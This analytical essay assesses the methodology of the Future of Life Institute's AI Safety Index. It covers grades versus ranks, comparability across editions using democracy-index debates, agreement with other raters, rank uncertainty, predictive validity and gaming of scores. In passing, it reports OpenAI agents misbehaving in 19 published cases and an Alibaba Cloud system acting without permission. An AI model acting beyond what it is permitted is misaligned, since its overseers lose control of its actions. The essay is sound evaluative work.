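Ranks have some advantages over absolute grades. A hospital that has to buy from one of the nine companies can use a ranking to choose between them, even if all nine are inadequate. Ranks also require less agreement about values. Someone who thinks FLI's standards are much too strict can still accept that Anthropic is more careful than Mistral. The line between a C and a D depends on how much caution is enough, and FLI, which drew up this scale, is a campaigning organisation. Absolute standards can also be so demanding that they stop separating companies, as in existential safety, where six of the nine got an F.

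The absolute standard should still decide an AI developer's band, because the public needs to know whether the most careful company is careful enough. The rank can appear beside the band for people choosing a supplier or an employer, with ties where scores are too close to separate. For example, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, whose scores differ by 0.01, would share fifth place.

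## Comparing companies over time when practices change quickly

xAI scored 1.17 in December 2025 and 0.65 in July 2026. The drop may mean that the company became less careful, but a score can also change when different people do the scoring, when they answer different questions, or when a company stops supplying information. Democracy indices have dealt with this problem for decades, and political scientists still disagree about how well their methods work.

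### How democracy indices keep years comparable

Freedom House normally lets analysts change last year's score only in response to a real event, although it occasionally records a gradual change without one. It also changes its questions slowly to keep each edition comparable with the one before. In 2018, for example, it dropped a question that had given traditional monarchies without political parties points for consulting the public. Dropping it affected very few countries.

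Under this rule, readers can look up the event behind nearly every change in a score. But a mistake in last year's score tends to carry over into this year's, and analysts can easily miss a slow decline that involves no dramatic event.

V-Dem reruns its statistical model on the whole series for each annual release, and its experts can revise scores they gave in earlier years. A country's score for 2015 may therefore differ between releases, so anyone comparing 2015 with 2025 should take both scores from the same release.

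### Did democracy decline, or did experts become stricter?

Both methods work only if experts' standards stay roughly the same from year to year. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), questioned whether they do. The global averages of V-Dem and Freedom House had fallen modestly over the previous decade, so Little and Meng looked for the same decline in facts that take little judgment to record.

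Little and Meng found few signs of democratic backsliding. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as in the late 1990s, and the winners' share of the vote in presidential elections had, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached a term limit tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. More journalists were in jail for their work, but the number murdered had fallen since about 2008. Little and Meng also combined 12 indicators, mostly about elections and limits on leaders' power, into one index, which in 2020 was almost as high as it had ever been.

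One possible explanation is that experts had become gloomier. News coverage of democratic decline grew quickly in the 2010s, and an expert who keeps reading about Hungary may judge a new media law elsewhere more harshly than they would have ten years earlier. Another explanation is that leaders had switched to subtler methods, which simple facts don't capture. Little and Meng doubted that this was the whole answer, because leaders who had become better at undermining democracy should have been winning more elections.

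They concede that democracy may be eroding only in ways that take judgment to detect, and they don't claim to have disproved the decline. Their own index falls from about 2018 if populous countries count for more, although that result depends heavily on India and China. Some of the experts suspected of bias took the criticism well. Members of Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists about American democracy, wrote in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (2024) that "if there is a problem here, we might be a part of it".

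Knutsen, Marquardt and eight colleagues, all of whom work on V-Dem, were less convinced. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), they argued that general gloom among experts should lower scores nearly everywhere. Yet between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index fell clearly in only 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100. Indicators of free expression and of pressure on civil society were among those that fell most often, while indicators of elections, such as vote buying, fell least often. The researchers also checked whether experts had lowered their scores for earlier years. Less than 1.4% of experts had changed their old scores on any indicator since 2019, and those who had didn't systematically lower them.

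Knutsen and colleagues also criticised the "objective" index. In one of its main sources, two people coding the same election agreed only 83% of the time on average. At least a quarter of the indicators were missing in 43% of country-years. Because all 12 indicators count equally, a country without term limits loses as much as one where nobody may vote. Rulers can also learn which abuses are easy to count and avoid those.

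The check on revised scores can miss bias, because a gloomier expert may mark only the newest year harshly and leave the old scores alone. That would look exactly like a real decline. Knutsen and colleagues admit that such a bias is difficult to distinguish from true change, and that their model probably couldn't correct for a shift shared by all of a country's experts. To make such a shift less likely, V-Dem has since 2020 asked newly recruited experts to score selected dates going back to 1900, so that they judge recent events against a longer history.

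*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom believed that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half answered a question about the world before one about their own country, and the rest did the reverse. If pessimism about the world affects experts' views of their own country, the first group should rate their country lower. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), the first group's average rating was 0.31 and the second's was 0.35, a difference that could easily be chance. Oddly, thinking about global democracy first did lower the experts' ratings of trends in local restaurant quality, from 0.71 to 0.63.

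Marquardt and colleagues conclude that global pessimism probably doesn't drive the measured decline, but the experiment only partly supports this. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on democracy runs from −0.11 to 0.02, so the effect could still be as large as the one on restaurants. Both groups had also read the same headlines for ten years before the survey, so the experiment tested the effect of a reminder, not of pessimism built up over the decade.

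Little and Meng point out in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that nobody in this dispute denies that some countries are backsliding. The disagreement is about the global average. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used only easily observed facts to predict the scores of existing indices, and found a decline that started later and was milder than in some of those indices. The most plausible reading of the evidence so far seems to be that experts may have exaggerated a real decline.

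### How much changes between two editions

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in February 2026, midway between the last two editions of the AI Safety Index. That version weakened the company's pledge to pause, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened theirs too. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), OpenAI's updated framework allows the company to adjust its requirements to competitors' behaviour. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

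Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. The reviewers may have thought other parts of the framework outweighed the retreat, since they praised its provisions for outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. But anyone who followed only the grade would have missed what the panel considered the most troubling development of the period.

Models change even faster than policies. In its December edition, the Future of Life Institute evaluated Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI on GPT-5, Google DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI on Grok 4. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025, and all four had released newer models by the time the report came out.

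Reviewers may also learn of events after the cut-off for the evidence file. FLI sent its panel the evidence file for its July report on 3 June 2026, but the report's introduction discusses an OpenAI plan of 8 June and an interview with Anthropic's chief executive published on 10 June. In December, FLI gave the date on which grading ended, but in July it didn't, so readers can't tell whether reviewers had seen this news when they chose their grades.

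Changes in the list of companies also affect the average score. It fell from 1.56 for eight companies in December to 1.27 for nine in July. Mistral joined in July with the lowest score, and without it the July average would have been 1.39, so its addition accounts for about 40% of the fall. The average could rise in the next edition if a low-scoring company is removed. FLI kept DeepSeek for one more edition although it had no top-ten model at the time of selection, and dropping it from the July list would raise the average by 0.10 with no change in any company's practices.

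Some companies also reorganise, which makes their grades harder to compare over time. OpenAI's for-profit arm has become a public benefit corporation, and xAI now goes by SpaceXAI. V-Dem has a similar problem with countries that split or merge, and it publishes a document that defines each country unit and the years it covers, according to *Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026). An index of AI developers should likewise define what each company's grades cover, such as whether xAI's governance grade includes the board of SpaceX.

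### Incidents that become public late

Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by the middle of that month, most of them from May or June. FLI's cut-off was 3 June, after any May cases but before nearly all of June. FLI's July summary of current harms mentions a lawsuit over a death linked to ChatGPT, but no misbehaving OpenAI agents. It does mention an Alibaba Cloud system that acted without permission, which reviewers thought the company had "properly addressed".

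If the next edition counts OpenAI's cases by the date they became public, incidents from the first half of 2026 will make the company seem to have become more careless in the second half. This method also rewards companies for delaying disclosure, since reporting an incident in May lowers a company's July grade and waiting until the autumn doesn't.

### What happened to xAI and DeepSeek?

FLI says keeping its indicators largely stable lets it track how each company's practices evolve. xAI and DeepSeek are a good test of this because their scores fell the most. FLI published exact domain scores in December but only letter grades in July.

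| Domain | xAI, December | xAI, July | DeepSeek, December | DeepSeek, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D (1.18) | D- | D (1.00) | F |
| Current harms | F (0.57) | F | D+ (1.67) | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ (1.50) | D | F (0.55) | F |
| Existential safety | F (0.40) | F | F (0.00) | F |
| Governance | D (1.20) | F | D (1.14) | F |
| Information sharing | C (2.20) | D | C- (1.74) | D- |
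| **Overall** | **1.17** | **0.65** | **1.02** | **0.47** |

In July, FLI added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on major incidents and one on military use. They can explain only a small part of the fall in overall scores. xAI could lose at most 0.57 points in that domain, which would account for at most 0.10 of the 0.52 points it lost overall. If FLI rounds grades down, as all 48 domain grades in the December edition suggest, DeepSeek's lower grade for current harms accounts for between 0.11 and 0.16 of the 0.55 points it lost overall.

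The worst conduct reviewers reported at xAI hardly affected its score, because the reports about Grok and sexual images count under current harms, where xAI already had an F. Most of the fall in its score must have come from other domains.

The missing survey is a more promising explanation for xAI's fall. In December xAI had no public whistleblowing policy, but it told FLI who oversaw whistleblowing, how independent its investigations were and how it protected staff from retaliation. It gave the reviewers no new answers in July. Governance and information sharing, where not answering probably hurts a company most, account for between 44% and 76% of the fall. However, DeepSeek also fell in both domains, and it answered neither survey.

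DeepSeek's governance grade fell from D to F between December and July, a change that is especially hard to explain by the company's conduct. FLI reported in both months that DeepSeek disclosed no whistleblowing policy, and in July it also reported no known case of retaliation.

The panel had changed in the meantime. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley left, and Robert Trager joined. Suppose five reviewers graded governance in December, and the two who left had graded DeepSeek one full grade higher than the other three did. If Trager agreed with those three, the average would have dropped by 0.4 with no change at DeepSeek. The actual drop was more than 0.44. Because the individual grades are secret, this example shows only that the change of panel could have caused a drop of about that size.

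Governance grades fell for OpenAI and the four lowest-ranked returning companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI and DeepSeek) but rose for Anthropic and Meta, so the panel had probably not become stricter with everyone. Anthropic had published its whistleblowing policy by then, and Meta had answered the survey after skipping it in December. Perhaps the reviewers had become harsher towards companies that disclose little. The July file also described new safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which may have raised the reviewers' expectations, although FLI told them not to use the laws as a grading standard.

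### Why the published data can't settle it

The problem is easy to write down:

change in score = change in conduct + change in disclosure + change in questions + change in scoring

FLI publishes the total on the left, and outsiders can put rough limits on the effect of new questions. They can't tell how much of the remaining change comes from the company's practices and how much from the panel's strictness. DeepSeek's published grades would be the same whether it had become much less careful or had changed nothing and been graded by a stricter panel.

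Looking for simple facts, as Little and Meng do, is of limited help here. Here are four such facts for the eight companies in both editions.

| Eight returning companies | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have a published safety framework | 5 | 5 |
| Have a public whistleblowing policy | 1 | 2 |
| Ran a human uplift trial on their flagship model | 0 | 0 |
| Answered FLI's survey | 5 | 5 |
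| Average score | 1.56 | 1.39 |

None of the four counts got worse, yet the average score fell by 0.16. A reader who accepts Little and Meng's argument might suspect that the reviewers had become more pessimistic, but Knutsen and colleagues' objection applies just as well. All five frameworks still exist, but four of the companies have weakened their pause commitments, and a count of frameworks doesn't measure that change. Experts have to read the text and judge it, which brings back the risk that their standards have shifted.

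### Ways to make editions comparable

Six reviewers served on both panels. For each domain and company, FLI could use its existing data to publish the average change in grades among those of the six who graded it both times. This would remove the effect of reviewers joining and leaving, but not the effect of the remaining reviewers all becoming stricter.

Reviewers could rescore old cases to detect changes in their standards. Before grading the next edition, each could regrade part of the December 2025 file, such as the governance evidence on DeepSeek and two other companies. If they now gave DeepSeek an average of 0.7 instead of 1.14, stricter scoring would explain about 0.44 points of any fall since then. Anchoring vignettes could serve the same purpose, but the old files already exist and contain real evidence. However, reviewers know what happened later, and a scandal in 2026 may affect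 how they read a policy from 2025. Rescoring would be most useful for new members, who have never applied the old standard.

A fixed core of indicators would keep scores comparable when the questions change. FLI kept 32 of its 34 indicators in December and all 35 of December's in July, so 32 appear in each of the last three editions. But it can't calculate a core score after the fact, because its reviewers grade whole domains. For current harms in July, it would have to ask them for two grades, one with the new indicators and one without. The core also shouldn't be the only score, because dangers change and companies learn what raises their grade. An index limited to the 2025 questions, for example, would have ignored military use.

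For testing and disclosure, it would make more sense to give each major model release its own dated score. A score for how OpenAI tested GPT-5 doesn't go out of date when GPT-5.1 appears. Users could compare one release with the next, and a company that rushed a launch wouldn't get credit for the care it took a year earlier. Governance changes more slowly, so the index could still score it once per edition. To keep the work manageable, staff could score the factual indicators at each launch and leave the rest to the panel. The index should cover only each company's most capable public model, or a developer could raise its average with many small, harmless releases.

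Some events, such as a new framework, a merger or a serious accident, matter too much to wait for the next edition. The index could publish a list of events that trigger an update and apply it to every company. Without such a list, it would probably update OpenAI's scores far more often than Mistral's, because more journalists write about OpenAI.

Freedom House's rule could also help here by having reviewers start from the previous grade and name the event or document behind any change. DeepSeek's F for governance would then have needed a reason that readers could check. But FLI shouldn't follow the rule too strictly. Its index has had only four editions, so some early grades are probably wrong, and reviewers should be able to give "the last grade was too generous" as a reason. Readers would then at least know that the scoring had changed rather than the company.

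When a company discloses incidents late, the index should correct the company's earlier score. FLI could record when each incident happened and when it became public, then publish a revised July 2026 score that includes OpenAI's cases from before 3 June. It should keep the original score visible next to the revision so that nobody can change past scores unnoticed. With these corrections, a company would no longer gain by delaying disclosure, but it could still avoid any penalty by never disclosing an incident. The index should therefore give OpenAI credit under incident reporting for publishing the 19 cases, and deduct more for an incident that a journalist or a court uncovers than for one the company reports itself.

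## Testing whether a high score means safer conduct

An index can be comparable across editions and still measure the wrong thing. Nobody can directly observe how careful a company is, so the evidence has to be indirect. The scores are probably informative if independent indices rank the same companies similarly, if the ranking stays similar under reasonable changes of method, and if high-scoring companies later do less harm. Researchers have plenty of data on how closely democracy indices agree and how uncertain their ranks are. For AI developers, the data allow only a rough check of agreement and uncertainty, and there is hardly any evidence on later harm.

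### Do the democracy indices agree?

Democracy indices mostly agree with one another. *Relationships between democracy measures*, a statistical comparison of old and new indices, gives a median correlation of 0.83 between pairs of indices, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. But highly correlated indices can still give a particular country very different scores. In *Measuring Democracy*, Paldam (2021) converted V-Dem's electoral index to the scale of Polity, an older index that runs from −10 to 10. The gap between the two was almost three points, which he takes as an estimate of the uncertainty in such measurements.

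High correlations between democracy indices across the whole world are easy to get, because any sensible index will put Norway far above North Korea. The indices agree much less on harder cases, such as the United States over its history, where the median correlation between two indices is below 0.5 and some pairs move in nearly opposite directions. *Varieties of Measurement* (Møller and Skaaning, 2021), which examined the EIU's index among others, concluded that users can't treat the indices as interchangeable.

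Indices can also agree because they share a source. The Unified Democracy Scores, for example, combine several existing indices, including Polity. If Polity is wrong about a country, the combined score will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and the two will appear to confirm each other. A milder version of this problem arises when indices use different experts who all read the same election monitors' report.

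### Do the rankings of AI developers agree?

The latest AI Safety Index, SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index have five companies in common. This is how each ranks the five.

| Company | FLI | SaferAI | Transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the transparency index) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
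| Meta | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of companies and *d* is the difference between a company's places in the two rankings. FLI and SaferAI differ by one place on Google DeepMind and one on Meta, so the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. The correlation is also 0.9 between FLI and the transparency index, and 0.7 between SaferAI and the transparency index.

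Five companies are too few for these high numbers to show much. They can be ordered in only 120 ways, and five of those orders would correlate with FLI's at 0.9 or better, so a random order would do this well about 4% of the time. That is reasonable evidence for something few people doubted, that the rankings have something in common.

Eight companies appear in both the FLI index and the transparency index, and the correlation between the two is 0.79. It rises to 0.93 without DeepSeek, which scores much higher on transparency than on safety, but is only 0.2 among the five companies below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The two rankings agree that these three companies are ahead of most of the others, but disagree about nearly all of the order below them. Democracy indices similarly agree mainly on extreme cases, such as Norway and North Korea.

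Some of the agreement also comes from shared sources. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, uses SaferAI's evidence, and builds on AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research. FLI's *Risk Governance* (2025), a score sheet in SaferAI's format, gave Anthropic 48% and Meta 15%. Later scores by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave the same companies 49% and 15% for governance. Treating these as independent opinions would probably count one opinion twice. In 2026 FLI left all the scoring to its own reviewers, which makes its scores more independent, but the reviewers still started from much of the same evidence.

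All three rankings also depend heavily on what companies publish. Anthropic ranks first among the five companies in each, which could mean that it is the most careful or that it writes the most thorough documents. A fourth ranking based on the same documents would not help decide between these explanations.

### How far raters of companies usually disagree

Investors have long used ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance record. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six leading raters' scores for the same 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The raters agreed least about governance, where the average correlation was 0.30.

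Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, correlate at 0.99. Credit raters all try to forecast whether a company will fail to repay its debts, and they work from financial reports that follow mature standards. In both ESG and AI safety, raters have no agreed definition of good performance, and companies have broad discretion over what to report.

Berg and colleagues sorted the 709 indicators into 64 categories, estimated how much weight each rater gave each category, and divided the raters' disagreement among three sources.

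| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One rater judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One rater counts lobbying and another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weights | Both count labour practices, but one gives them more weight | 6% |

The results were similar for a later year and for different categories. If they hold for AI developers too, arguments about how to weight FLI's six domains matter much less than arguments about what the evidence shows. SaferAI and FLI differ mostly in scope, because SaferAI scores only safety frameworks. Comparing its scores with FLI's grades for frameworks alone would therefore bring the two closer together than reweighting FLI's domains would. Even then, FLI puts Google DeepMind slightly ahead of Meta, while SaferAI puts it one percentage point behind.

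Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect. A rater who scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others, and this explained 15% of the variation in category scores after they accounted for the company and the category. Anthropic leads five of FLI's six domains. It may deserve to, but a reviewer who admires its research might also grade its whistleblowing policy more generously. FLI could check this with the grades it already holds. A halo effect is likely if the reviewers who grade Anthropic higher than their colleagues do in one domain also grade it higher than their colleagues do in the others.

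### How uncertain is a company's place?

Høyland, Moene and Willumsen (2009), in *The Tyranny of International Index Rankings*, estimated the uncertainty in country rankings from three well-known indices. They treated each indicator as an imperfect signal of a country's underlying quality. If all the indicators put countries in the same order, the ranking would be exact. The more the indicators conflict, the more places a country could plausibly occupy.

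In the UN's Human Development Index, 31 countries had at least a 5% chance of belonging in the top ten, and none had more than a 75% chance. Freedom House did better, with 17 candidates for its top ten and 16 for its bottom ten, but its data couldn't separate the seven countries with perfect marks on everything. The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking was much less certain in the middle, where Malaysia's 95% interval ran from 14th to 60th place.

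The official order was still a good estimate, at least for human development, where it correlated at 0.995 with the re-estimated order, but presenting it as certain was a mistake. According to the University of Oslo's *Dubious rankings with great political significance*, the World Bank responded to the study by presenting its rankings with slightly less certainty.

This method would need care with AI developers because it treats conflict between indicators as noise. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing and D+ for existential safety may both be accurate, since a company can be open about having no good plan. It would be better to vary the things that are truly uncertain. FLI could run a simulation like this:

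1. Pick reviewers at random from the panel, allowing repeats, and recalculate every company's domain grades from their scores alone.
2. Draw a random weight for each domain, between half and twice its usual weight, and rescale the weights to add up to 100%.
3. Replace each undisclosed practice with a random score from a range announced in advance.
4. Rank the companies, record their places, and repeat 10,000 times.

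FLI would then publish, for each company, the range of ranks that contains its place in 90% of the runs. The third step would need data FLI doesn't collect now, such as the lowest and highest plausible grades wherever a company has disclosed little.

Outsiders can't run the first step without the individual grades, but they can approximate it. If four reviewers grade each domain, each is typically off by 0.75 points, and their errors are independent, then each company's overall score has a standard error of about 0.15. The table shows how often adjacent companies in the July 2026 ranking would swap places.

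| Neighbours | Gap in score | Chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.38 | 4% |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 0.27 | 10% |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | 0.69 | Under 0.1% |
| Meta and Z.ai | 0.44 | 2% |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | 0.01 | 48% |
| Alibaba Cloud and xAI | 0.22 | 15% |
| xAI and DeepSeek | 0.18 | 20% |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | 0.14 | 25% |

The top four places in the ranking look fairly stable, unlike the bottom five. Varying the weights would make the lower places even less stable, since xAI moves up two places if current harms have no weight.

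The assumption about undisclosed practices can matter even more. In the earlier example, Company X had 12 points on four disclosed indicators and six unknowns, while Company Y had 24 points and no unknowns. If the simulation draws each unknown evenly from 0 to 4, X finishes ahead of Y as often as behind. If it draws them from 0 to 2, X can never finish ahead. FLI should publish results for more than one range, including a pessimistic one, or secretive companies will benefit from a generous assumption that readers don't notice.

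In past editions, too, ranks were more stable at the top than below. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the first three places in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and in both editions since. But in December 2025, only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, so small changes in score could reorder those companies. The transparency index has been much less stable. Stanford CRFM reports that of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI held the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. Both the index's indicators and the companies' willingness to answer changed in between.

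### Do scores predict anything?

A ranking could be stable and accepted by every rater and still fail to predict what happens next. *COVID-19 Lays Bare the Pseudo-Science of the Index Industry*, published by CIPS, a research centre at the University of Ottawa, gives the example of the Global Health Security Index, which scored countries' readiness for epidemics shortly before the pandemic. The index ranked the United States first and New Zealand 35th, yet New Zealand was free of COVID-19 when the article appeared. This is only one pandemic, and being an island may have helped New Zealand. But the index mostly measured what countries were able to do, and the outcome also depended on what their leaders chose to do. An index of AI developers could fail in the same way if it scores a company's safety team and the chief executive ignores the team's advice.

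The article also faults a corruption index for ranking the United States and Britain among the least corrupt countries just before the 2008 financial crisis. That seems less fair, because the index covered public-sector corruption and was not presented as a forecast of banking crises. The builders of an AI safety ranking should say what it is meant to predict before anyone tests it.

**Outside test results** are the easiest outcome to compare. FLI's grades for current harms rest largely on benchmarks and known incidents, so they can serve as a rough check on the other five domains. The rank correlation between the letter grades for current harms and the average of the other five is 0.73 across all nine companies, but only 0.06 across the bottom six. Alibaba Cloud, for example, got an F for risk assessment, yet reviewers called its benchmark performance "stronger than expected". This is a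 weak test, because the same panel graded both sides and the comparison didn't test a forecast. Still, it suggests that a lower-ranked company's published paperwork is a poor guide to how its models behave.

**Broken commitments** are a poor test of the ranking on their own, because a company that never made a pledge can't break one. The four highest-ranked companies have all weakened their pledges to pause, but this doesn't show that they behave less safely than DeepSeek, which made no such pledge. A company can also drop a commitment before its framework is final. As Stelling and colleagues report, xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with cyber capabilities above those thresholds, then published a final framework in August that omitted the thresholds. Anyone who checked only the final version would find no broken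 promise. A fair test would have to list each company's commitments, including drafts, on the day the scores are published, and then count the share that the company keeps.

**Incidents** are what people care about most, and the hardest outcome to use. Here are two invented companies over one year.

| | Large, open company | Small, secretive company |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | 50 million |
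| Serious incidents | 20 | 10 |
| Share that becomes public | 80% | 20% |
| Public incidents | 16 | 2 |
| Public incidents per 100 million users | 1.6 | 4 |
| All incidents per 100 million users | 2 | 20 |

In the public record, the large company looks eight times as bad as the small one. Dividing by the number of users reverses the order, but the small company then looks only 2.5 times as dangerous, when it is really ten times as dangerous. Correcting for openness would require knowing how many incidents stay hidden, which outsiders don't know. A company that kept quiet about cases like the 19 that OpenAI published would appear to have none.

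Counting past catastrophes doesn't help us tell which company is more likely to cause one. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 3% chance. There is an 82% chance that neither causes one in five years, which would leave both with a count of zero.

The most practical test would use smaller outcomes that don't depend on the company's honesty. FLI could freeze its July 2026 scores and name in advance a dozen outcomes for the following year, such as results on benchmarks that the index doesn't use, findings in the audits that Illinois requires, and whether each new model came with a test report on release day. None of these should already count towards the score, or the index would be partly predicting its own inputs. The scores should also predict the outcomes better than a simple forecast, such as that each company will do as well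 as it did the year before. With nine companies, one round would prove little, but five or six could show whether the scores have any predictive value.

### When the score becomes a target

Even an index that predicts safer conduct well may stop doing so once companies try to raise their scores. If careful companies tend to publish longer test reports, an index that rewards length will work only until careless companies start writing long reports too. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

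The US State Department publishes a yearly report that grades governments on their efforts against human trafficking. In *Politics by Number* (2015), the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that this grading made governments more likely to outlaw trafficking. A new criminal law is a real change, but it is also easy to show a grader, and it helps victims only if the police enforce it.

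Høyland and colleagues collected more blatant cases, which they call rank-seeking. A senior Malaysian official announced the aim of moving from 24th place in *Doing Business* into the top ten. Kyrgyzstan's economy minister hoped for the top twenty within three years, although the country's 95% interval ran from 117th to 167th place. Macedonia bought a full-page advertisement in an *Economist* publication to celebrate its rise. Høyland and colleagues argue that rank-seeking is worthwhile when indicators determine rank precisely but are only loosely linked to real performance. By that standard, AI developers have a strong temptation to seek rank. A company can easily see that it lacks a public whistleblowing policy, and publishing one is far easier than changing how managers treat people who complain.

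It is unclear whether grading has changed AI developers' conduct or only their documents. In *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), gave Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy as an example of improvement, but that is a change in disclosure. The Summer 2025 report found slightly better model cards at the leading companies, though one reviewer warned that the tests behind them still missed basic standards of risk assessment. In 2026, FLI found a similar gap in whistleblowing policies. The published policies offer several ways to report a concern, but even the best policies score at or near zero on how the company must investigate it.

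FLI found in 2026 that Meta had run more evaluations than before, but it doesn't attribute the increase to the index. It also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model FLI assessed. Companies have published fuller safety frameworks, but FLI notes that legal deadlines in the United States and the EU were approaching, so the law may explain this more than the ranking does. Grading has probably encouraged some disclosure, but there is little sign that it has made any company test more or launch later.

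FLI could run an experiment to test whether its index causes companies to improve. It could draw up 40 possible new indicators, pick 20 at random, and announce that only those will count in the next edition. A year later, it would score all nine companies on all 40. If companies improved more on the announced indicators, the index caused the difference. FLI could also see whether the improvement was mostly in documents rather than conduct.

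Several rankings with different methods are also harder to game, since a company can't easily write one document that scores well on all of them. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings partly because a single standard would be easier to manipulate. But a company with conflicting grades may not know what to improve, or may just advertise its best grade.

### Is a published policy worth anything?

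There is a good case for counting published commitments in a company's score. Employees can quote a published policy to their managers, journalists can compare it with events, and in California a court may be able to fine the company for violating it. If Anthropic had not put its promise to pause in writing, reviewers could not have seen that it had retreated from it. Stelling and colleagues add that when one company commits to something, its competitors find it harder to claim that it's impractical. They also concede that public grading may lead companies to make strong commitments mainly to improve their reputation. Even a promise made for that reason gives outsiders something to enforce, so it deserves some credit, but less than evidence that the company has kept it.

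The more serious objection is that a ranking can make an unsafe leader look safe. Some company always comes first, and "ranked first for safety" sounds like an endorsement even when the grade is a C+. Several of FLI's reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI, the top two, as "racing towards recursive self-improvement, risking an irreversible loss of control". (Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems.) One of them called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". A customer who saw only the ranking would not know that some of the graders hold these views.

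The ranking could do harm if lawmakers concluded from it that the top-ranked company needs no supervision, or if it helped that company attract the money and staff to build more dangerous systems sooner. It could also do good by moving customers from careless companies to more careful ones. Which effect is larger depends partly on how people quote the result. FLI could let companies use its name in advertising only if they print their grade and the reviewers' main criticism next to their rank. To advertise its first place, Anthropic would then have to print its C+ and the words "entirely inadequate" beside it.
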